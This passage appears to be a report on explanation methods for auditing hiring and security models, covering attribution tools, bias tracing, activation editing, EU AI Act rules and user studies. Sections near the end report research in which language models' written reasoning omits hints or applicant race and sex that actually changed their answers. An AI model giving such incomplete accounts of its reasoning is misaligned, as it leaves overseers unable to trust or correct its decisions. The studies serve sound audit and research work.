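The employment gap, a period without a job, accounts for more than half of the difference. The officer should still check the individual values combined in the last row before adding up the rows, because a difference of 0.02 could be the sum of +0.08 and −0.06.

This is a good lead, but it doesn't prove that the employment gap caused the low selection rate. The table explains average scores, but selection depends on who passes the cut-off. If employment gaps mostly lower the scores of applicants who would have failed anyway, they will barely affect the number of interviews. The officer can check by giving all applicants the same value for employment gaps and counting how many decisions change.

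Related features are another problem. Someone with a long employment gap usually has fewer years of experience, so the two features may give the model similar information. SHAP's estimates are less reliable for such features, and if the maintainer deletes one, a retrained model may rely more on the other.

The attribution also doesn't show whether the difference is unfair. If the job is driving a lorry and fewer women in the sample have the licence, the licence will account for part of the difference, but the employer still needs licensed drivers. A model can also be unfair when the share for sex is zero, because it may use proxies for sex. The officer needs evidence from outside the model to judge whether it should penalise an employment gap. In the example, performance reviews show that employees who once had a gap do as well as their colleagues, so there is little reason to penalise it.

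Nakao and colleagues describe several ways to correct a model, such as rebalancing the training data or changing the weights of attributes. Their prototype, for loan decisions, showed people why the model made a prediction and let them change the weights. Two of the five authors worked for the technology company Fujitsu. In the hiring example, the maintainer removes the employment gap and retrains the model. The officer then tests it on applications the maintainer did not use for training.

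The new selection rates are 29% for men and 25% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.86. This is a clear improvement, but with 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.75 to 1.00, so the true value could still be below the warning level. The officer should also check whether the model is still accurate, whether the error rates have changed, and whether the postcode or another feature now causes the bias that the employment gap caused before. If the results are still good after these checks, the organisation can release the model and keep copies of the model and the test applications.

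### When the ratio falls after release

Six months later, the selection rates are 27% and 20%, and the impact ratio has fallen to 0.74. Because the samples are small, the officer should first check whether chance could explain the fall. If chance doesn't explain it, the applicants or the model may have changed. Here "the model" includes the cut-off, the software that prepares the data and, for a language model, the instructions. The officer can find out which changed by using the copies kept at release to run both versions of the model on both the old and new applications.

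| Illustration: impact ratio | Test applications from before release | Applications from the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Model now in use | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Both versions give the same results, so the applicants must have changed. If the model had changed, the two rows would differ. A company that rents its model from a supplier often can't keep a copy, but it can still run the old test applications through the current version and check whether the results have changed.

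The officer can repeat the table of mean attributions on the new applications to see what has changed. Suppose recent work experience now accounts for much more of the difference in scores than it did at release, because the recruitment team advertised to people returning to work after several years away and many women responded. The model is the same, but the weight it gives to recent experience, which seemed harmless with the earlier applicants, now excludes the people the company wanted to attract. Retraining on the old data would not help, so the company has to decide how much recent experience the job requires.

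### Tracing bias to the training data

An attribution points to a feature, but the maintainer may need to know which training records led the model to use it. Pradhan and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. SHAP or LIME might attribute a woman's low prediction mostly to her sex and her being unmarried. The underlying problem is that the income column in the training data records household income for married people. Because the dataset contains more married men than married women, the model learns that men earn more.

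To find such problems, the researchers built Gopher, an earlier system that looks for groups of training records whose removal would make the model less biased. It measures a group's responsibility as

$$R(S) = \frac{\text{bias before removing } S - \text{bias after removing } S}{\text{bias before removing } S}$$

In the hiring example, if removing some records and retraining reduced the demographic parity difference from 9 points to 4, those records would have a responsibility of 5/9, or 56%.

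Gopher describes each group with a short pattern, such as "female and aged 45 or over". It starts with broad patterns and combines the promising ones into narrower ones. Retraining the model without each group's records would take far too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of removing them with influence functions, which approximate how the model's parameters would change without those records. It then ranks small groups with a large effect highest and leaves out patterns that mostly repeat another.

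On a German credit-risk dataset of 1,000 bank customers, the model favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and removing their records reduced the bias by 55.2%. Pradhan and colleagues confirmed this figure by retraining the model. A second group, with 6.25% of the data, accounted for 35.8% of the bias. When they inspected these records, they found that most of the older customers were labelled "low risk".

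The labels may still have been correct. Older customers may really have repaid more often, and deleting correct records to balance the outcome could make the model less accurate. Gopher can also suggest changing records instead of deleting them. For the group of older women, it suggested changing their records to describe men under 45, which reduced the bias by 42%. This helps diagnose the bias because it shows how strongly the result depends on age, but a maintainer shouldn't train a model on records of invented people.

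Gopher worked less well on neural networks, where its estimates were much too low. The top pattern for the income data covered 7.9% of the records, and removing those records reduced the bias by only 12%. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, would have eliminated nearly all of the bias, but Gopher ranked this pattern low because the group is so large. The broader pattern is more useful here because it leads directly to the mistake in the income column.

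### Editing a language model that screens applicants

Developers rarely publish a large language model's training data, so few organisations could trace the model's bias to it. Organisations usually instruct the model not to discriminate instead. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well such instructions work. Marks works for Anthropic, and the tests included the company's Claude models.

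The researchers gave language models real CVs from the IT sector and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They also tried four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, all the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found.

The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even though the instructions against bias were still there. The difference for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever there was a bias, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

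The bias remained about the same when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity, a possible cause, from Meta's company description. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the bias in one setting, but it came back with the top-10% rule. An officer who tests a hiring model with a simplified prompt could therefore approve a system that behaves differently when recruiters use it.

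The models' rationales did not reveal this bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Comparing the paired decisions made the bias obvious, but an officer reading the rationales one by one would have found nothing suspicious.

Removing names is not enough either. When the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, several models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities because a college may also suggest prestige or a region.

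Their alternative was to edit the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction, **u**, that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model runs, the method changes each activation **v** to

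$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \bigl(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}\rangle - b\bigr)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is the position of the activation along the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves down by 0.8. Every applicant ends up at 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The method does this at every layer and for every piece of text.

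Karvonen and Marks obtained the directions from artificial scenarios, then tested them on the real CVs. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit also reduced bias from college names, which supports the idea that the models were inferring race from the colleges. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model.

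Editing the model's internals worked much better than instructions, but an organisation can only do this if it has access to them. The researchers edited four open-weight models but could not edit Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini. They compared only two races and two genders, and they left out the detailed job descriptions that a real recruiter would normally provide. The biases may also differ in size in newer models.

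### Letting a person choose what to remove

Karvonen and Marks had to know in advance that race and gender were the problem. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed SHIFT, a method for cases where nobody knows what the model is wrongly using. A program breaks the model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and picks out the features that most affect the decision. A person inspects each of these and decides whether it is relevant to the task, and the maintainer switches off those that aren't. The maintainer can then retrain the model to recover some of the lost accuracy.

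To test the method, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training biography correctly by learning gender instead of profession. The program found 67 important features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

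They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table below, "gender match" is how often the classifier's answer corresponds to the person's gender. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

| Version | Correct profession | Gender match | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
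| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Human judgement helped, since accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9% when a program used the balanced data to choose which 55 features to switch off. SHIFT also needed features that a person could understand. The researchers tried the same method with individual neurons, but could make sense of almost none of them.

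This is more direct evidence for explanations than most technical papers offer, because the correction depended on a person understanding them. But Marks and colleagues made the judgements themselves and had built the bias into the data, so they knew what to look for. An ethics officer might overlook a subtle proxy or switch off a feature the task needs. The model, Pythia-70M, was also much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks edited, with about 70 million parameters compared with at least 12 billion.

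### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article mentions taking interpretation tools into account, but it doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other kind of explanation.

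Providers must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But someone who knows about this tendency can still accept a wrong verdict when tired. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act's focus on providers neglects a system's design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the deployer decides how many applications each recruiter has to check.

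An officer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, but EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from using data on ethnicity, religion or health. This prohibition doesn't cover data on sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need the prohibited data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The amendment doesn't require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

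The conditions require the organisation to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion could make monitoring difficult, because the officer may no longer have the data to repeat the original test if the impact ratio for an ethnic group falls six months after release. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the wider exception as giving companies more flexibility to test recruitment tools, although the legal analysis remains demanding.

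The July amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. They will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Under the recitals, providers should be able to use the exception for sensitive data earlier to prepare. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring model released in 2026 could therefore stay in use past December 2027 without having to meet the new oversight rules.

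## Technical tests: whether explanations describe the model correctly

An attribution can lead an analyst to the right script, or an ethics officer to the right feature, only if it describes the model correctly. Researchers can test this property, called faithfulness, without asking anyone to judge an alert or approve a model.

The most direct test is to remove the features listed as most important in the explanation. If the explanation attributes a PDF's high score to an embedded script, the score should fall when researchers delete the script. The test can mislead if two features carry the same information, because the model may still flag the file when only one is missing. Removal can also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a PDF with an instruction to run a script but no script.

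Another test is to explain the same file more than once. LIME and some versions of SHAP use random samples, so two runs can give different lists of features. Researchers can also compare the lists different methods produce. Two methods may disagree because they define importance differently, and agreement doesn't prove they are right. But large differences mean the analyst's next step depends on which method the product uses.

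Researchers can also plant a fault by training a model to rely on something irrelevant, then check whether the explanation reveals it. In this test they know what the explanation should show, which they rarely know with a real model. None of these tests fully protects against a dishonest developer, who can build a model whose explanations mislead.

### An early comparison on security models

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six attribution methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDFs, and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (which other researchers had designed for security) need only a model's inputs and outputs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP calculate the shares from the network's internal parameters.

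For the removal test, the researchers set the *k* most important features of an input *x* to zero and recorded the model's score for the class *c* that it had originally chosen:

$$DA_k(x) = f_c(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)$$

They repeated this for growing values of *k* and measured the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that the score fell quickly, so the explanation had picked features that mattered to the model. To compare two lists of top features, *T*ᵢ and *T*ⱼ, they calculated the share of features that appeared in both:

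$$IS(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

They used the top 10 features, or the top 50 for the Android detector that reads an app's raw instructions. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Needs the model's parameters | Removal score (lower is better) | Overlap between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
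| LRP | Yes | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did best overall. Repeated SHAP runs on the same PDF shared only about four of their ten most important features, so an analyst who opened an alert twice might start with a different feature each time. Using more random samples would probably make the lists more stable but take longer. Stability is not enough, though, because LIME did slightly better on average in the removal test than Gradients, which always produces the same list.

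For the source code model, the six methods all gave different top features. One program copied 100 characters into a space for 50. Integrated Gradients highlighted an earlier command that filled the text with characters. LIME highlighted the copying command and marked the earlier one as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, because the copying command contains the mistake. But the model may have relied on something else, in which case LIME's explanation would be wrong about the model. In practice, some analysts have also found contradictory SHAP and LIME outputs confusing.

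Sometimes a method produced no usable explanation. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a share of zero. SHAP relies on altered copies of the app that change the model's verdict, but random deletions from a harmless app rarely make it look malicious. In that dataset, only 31% of the harmless apps produced enough changed verdicts for a usable explanation. This could be a serious problem when an analyst investigates why the model passed a malicious file (a false negative).

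The explanations were more useful for finding faults in the models. They showed that the PDF detector depended heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, but a detector that depends on it so much could miss malicious files that contain none. Other influential features, such as the number of US letter-sized pages, had little to do with security. Warnecke and colleagues found such irrelevant features in all four models. A maintainer could use these findings to clean up the training data.

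A SOC that rents its detector usually can't use the best methods in this comparison because it has no access to the model's parameters. The researchers tried training substitute models on the original model's outputs and explaining the substitutes instead. With LRP, the substitutes' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% for Android apps and 55% for PDFs. This overlap was higher than with the methods that use only inputs and outputs, but several of the ten features would still differ.

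### A different ranking for intrusion alerts

In 2025, Kalakoti and colleagues tested four explanation methods on the model that sorts alerts at Tallinn University of Technology. The model classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly. The researchers had selected equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts, so the error rate could differ in a live queue. They then explained 2,000 of the model's outputs with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

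Instead of removing the top features, they replaced random groups of features with baseline values. If *B* is such a group and *x*_B is the altered alert, the faithfulness score is the correlation

$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_B)\right)$$

A score of 1 would mean that the features' shares perfectly predict how far the model's output falls when those features are missing. The researchers also measured how much an explanation changes when the alert changes slightly. Finally, they counted how many of the five features named by the SOC's analysts were among the method's top five.

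| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Change after a small alteration (lower is better) | Share of analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.362 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.177 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT was clearly the best of the four, and Integrated Gradients was the least faithful by this measure. In the same study, Integrated Gradients came second on another measure of faithfulness, which adds features in order of importance and checks how the model's probability changes. It had also led the earlier benchmark, but the models, data and tests there were different, so both results could be right. A SOC should therefore test explanations on its own model instead of relying on a published ranking.

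Explanation methods with the same name can also work differently. Warnecke and colleagues used a version of SHAP that relies on random samples, while Kalakoti and colleagues used one that uses the network's internals. A product that advertises "SHAP explanations" could use either.

Kalakoti and colleagues use "reliability" to mean agreement with the analysts, which is different from faithfulness. If the model ignored one of the analysts' features, a faithful explanation would leave that feature out and score lower on reliability. They also measured what fraction of the total attribution fell on the analysts' features. DeepLIFT averaged 0.78 on this measure, but the standard deviation was about 25, so the average means very little. The spread is probably so large because positive and negative attributions nearly cancel out in some alerts, so the fraction is divided by a total close to zero.

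### Faults that the reviewer does not expect

Ethics officers often don't know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help in this situation in an earlier study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class. For example, every X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag.

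To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes and measured how often the model switched to the planted class. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%. They then compared the attribution maps, which show how important each part of an image is, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

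When the tag was in the X-ray, four attribution methods highlighted it fairly well. For the hand X-rays, their maps for the model that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. But their maps for the normal model, which didn't rely on the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, the two models' ranges were almost the same. A reviewer could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal model uses a shortcut.

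A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On such images, the maps of the faulty and normal hand X-ray models differed visibly for three of the methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The reviewer would still have trouble using these differences, because there is usually no normal model for comparison and nothing in the image points to the missing tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

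The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. TCAV produced fewer false alarms, but the user has to think of the right concept first. A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on an output, but it required the reviewer to pick an image with the planted signal.

In a test of whether people could use the explanations, 200 participants rated dog-breed models from 1 ("definitely not" fit for deployment) to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. People who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. The median was 3 among people who saw any of the three explanations but received no warning about possible shortcuts, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Only people who had received a warning and used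 TCAV gave it a median of 2.

These results apply to images. An ethics officer who checks a table of job applications can see every feature's name, and a name like "postcode" is easier to question than a slight blur.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. Five of the seven authors worked for the company Tenyks. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple images for each planted signal, then trained a program to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On models it had not seen before, the program was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With attribution maps, it was right 84% to 90% of the time even on images from the affected class that didn't contain the signal.

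This weakens the conclusion that attributions are uninformative when the signal is missing. But the program had learned from labelled examples of models with the same planted fault, and an officer looking for an unknown bias has no such examples.

### Three uses of explanations against bias

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined explanations for language models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They tested 16 variants of attribution methods on five models and looked for bias by race, gender and religion. They left out comments with slurs because a slur can be legitimate evidence of toxicity.

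They first tested whether attributions can identify individual biased predictions. For each comment, they recorded the largest attribution, positive or negative, given to a word that names a group, such as "black" or "Muslim". Then they replaced the word with those for other groups and measured how much the model's probability for its original verdict changed:

$$IU(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g' \in G'} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \right|$$

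Here *G*′ is the set of other groups, and *x*^(g′) is the comment rewritten to mention group *g*′. A large value means the prediction depends on which group the comment mentions.

The best methods detected such predictions well. For one model, the researchers split 4,000 predictions about race-related comments into two halves by a gradient-based attribution. In the half with higher attributions, changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points in the other half.

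Asking a language model to find the bias worked less well. When the same model was asked to judge its own predictions, it flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and these were less biased on average than the ones it did not flag. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average change of 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the rest. The researchers also had it pick the five words that best explained each prediction, then checked whether these included a group word. This check separated biased from unbiased predictions less clearly than the attribution did.

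However, an officer might not need the attribution, because replacing the group words tests for bias directly and both methods require the same list of words. If a model treats a dialect as a sign of toxicity, neither method will detect this unless the list includes words from that dialect.

Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked the models by how much weight each gave to group words in a validation set, according to its attributions, then compared the ranking with the models' bias on a test set. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring bias directly on the validation set, which ranked models such as Qwen and Llama perfectly. Training or instructing a model to be less biased can change how its attributions behave, so a model that shows lower attributions for group words isn't necessarily fairer than another. Attributions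 also often take more computing time than measuring bias directly.

The third use, training a fairer model, was more successful. The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words to the usual training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The value α sets the strength of the penalty. This training reduced the differences in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Other measures improved for some types of bias but not all. Conventional methods had more mixed results. For instance, when one model was trained on extra comments with the group words swapped, the average effect of changing the race fell from 3.17 points to 0.50, but its measure of racial differences in false negative rates rose from 10 to 18.

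In this training, a program uses the attributions, so nobody has to understand them. But the training can make later checks harder. Attributions based on attention (the network's internal weighting of words) became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, especially when the training had also used them. Methods that delete one word at a time still worked. A maintainer who trains a model with one kind of attribution should therefore reserve another kind for the officer's audit.

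### Whether rationales mention what changed the answer

Researchers often test a language model's rationales by asking it a question once without a hint and once with one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later adopted the design of that experiment.

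Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often than smaller ones.

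The model mentioned the hint in its reasoning 79% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from an unauthorised copy of the answer key, 54% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. In a SOC, an agent that adopts an analyst's suggestion could likewise leave the suggestion out of its rationale and cite only the logs.

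Users may also see less than the researchers did, because the figures above cover the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer. With a simpler keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, but discussing a hint may also be unnecessary in a short answer to a multiple-choice question. Either way, a SOC that saves only the final report could lose evidence of what influenced the verdict.

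The percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is checked. For Young's main results, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. This gave an overall rate of 70%. A second procedure, which accepted certain keywords and sent the remaining cases to three other models, gave 83%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with 99% under this procedure but seventh with 68% under Claude's judgments. Nobody checked a sample by hand. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in the earlier one, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

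*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to look for arguments in favour of an answer. If those arguments lead the model to choose that answer, its rationale describes a real part of the process but omits what started it. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect. These are good reasons not to treat the acknowledgement rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. For an ethics officer, however, the omission can matter most, as in the hiring decisions that Karvonen and Marks tested.

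*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated search for such omissions in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The search reports a bias only if changing a characteristic has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and that characteristic rarely appears in the model's reasoning. An officer could use such a search to identify characteristics to investigate without relying on the rationales.

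### When a correct explanation does not help

Even a faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. Warnecke and colleagues found that explanations for the source code model often highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs. These explanations may accurately describe a model that learned poor rules, and the maintainer could conclude from them that the training data needs improving. But they would be almost no help to an analyst deciding whether the code is vulnerable.

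A better faithfulness score also does not guarantee that an explanation is better for the task. Wang and colleagues found that the faithfulness of an attribution method did not determine how well it detected biased predictions, and they also tested with people whether the attributions helped with fairness audits. Nadeem and colleagues give examples from network security in which explanations mislead a model's designer. Technical tests can rule out explanations that describe the model badly, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether the remaining ones improve decisions.

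## Controlled experiments on checking alerts

Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people similar alerts with and without explanations and counting the correct answers. In the fairest experiments, people see the model's verdict or score in both conditions.

### Students judging predictions with SHAP

In an earlier study from 2019, Weerts and colleagues ran two such experiments with 159 people, most of them students, using alerts unrelated to security. One of the three researchers worked for Rabobank, a Dutch bank. In the first experiment, a model used five facts from census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each alert was a prediction that someone did, and 102 undergraduates judged whether it was correct.

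The students judged ten alerts twice, first with the person's details and the model's confidence score, and then with the SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. This difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment that is too small can miss a real benefit. The researchers therefore tested whether the two results were close enough to count as equal, and concluded that any difference was smaller than 5 percentage points.

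However, students who had already answered once could repeat their answer. The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate students, checked predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics, and each saw SHAP values for only half of the cases. Again, accuracy did not differ significantly, but this result is much less precise. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the 95% confidence interval ran from about half the odds of a correct answer to 2.6 times the odds.

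The explanations did change what people thought about. When SHAP attributed much of a prediction to a pupil's absences, 11 of 29 participants mentioned the absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who judged the same case without SHAP. Attention to a feature helps only if the feature distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones, and a feature can contribute heavily to both.

Groups of students in the first experiment also wrote down how they reached their decisions. They mentioned the model's confidence score more often than anything except the person's details. If an explanation seemed counterintuitive, they typically mentally adjusted the score. Weerts and colleagues worried about this reliance on the score because such scores often don't match the true probabilities, which was also the problem with the flagged PDF's score of 0.77.

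### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

The models in these experiments used five and thirteen features, few enough for a person to read easily one by one. Explanations might be more useful to a professional who has to read a hundred. Two later experiments tested this with fraud analysts, whose work resembles triage. A model with 111 features scored payments to an online retailer. The system automatically approved low-risk payments and rejected high-risk ones, and the analysts checked most of the payments in between.

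In the first experiment, from 2021, Jesus and colleagues showed three professional analysts the payment data alone, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data with the score and an explanation. The explanations listed six features and their contributions, calculated by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

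Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same analysts but different payments, as described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Four of the nine researchers worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The team kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The team also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the IP address.

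| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
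| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but 11 points less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover 6 to 9 of those points. Jesus and colleagues reported that this improvement was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts more accurate, and adding explanations slowed them down without improving accuracy further.

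### Why the realistic design changed the conclusion

The artificial fraud rate accounts for part of the difference. Accuracy is an average over legitimate and fraudulent payments, so it depends on how many there are of each:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{share of legitimate payments approved} + p\times\text{share of frauds blocked}$$

where *p* is the fraud rate. In 2021, the analysts with data only blocked 36% of the frauds and wrongly blocked 16% of the legitimate payments. If they had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77%. The same calculation gives 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with the explanations. Data alone would therefore no longer have been the best condition.

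The calculation doesn't explain why the score helped in 2022, since the score would still have been the worst condition in 2021. The analysts may have behaved differently when fraud was as rare as they expected. Chance may also have played a part, because the first experiment used only 200 payments for each condition without an explanation, while the second used 500 for every condition.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of this job, because someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With the weights they chose, the formula is

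$$\text{loss} = \frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

Here *V* is the total value of the missed frauds, the wrongly blocked payments or all the legitimate payments. A missed fraud costs three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, may have to pay penalties and may attract more fraud. A blocked customer often pays another way, so the cost is lower. The 4 is the sale itself plus later purchases worth three times as much.

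In an invented example, 20 payments of $100 include three frauds. An analyst who approves everything makes three errors and loses $900 of a possible $6,800, or 13%. Another analyst, who misses one fraud and blocks two honest customers, also makes three errors but loses only $460, or 7%. The weights are rough, since the researchers set them after the experiment using sales data and the analysts' estimates.

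None of the explanations significantly reduced the loss in 2022. Compared with the score alone, SHAP added 16 seconds per payment to the analysts' time and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant increases. With the score alone, the analysts had been 28 seconds faster per payment than with the data only. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, because each escalation added 600 seconds to the recorded time and the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%.

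The explanations made the analysts more confident without making them more accurate. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They rated the information in the placebos much lower than in the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good with either. A SOC that chooses an explanation by asking its analysts whether they like it could therefore buy one that doesn't help them.

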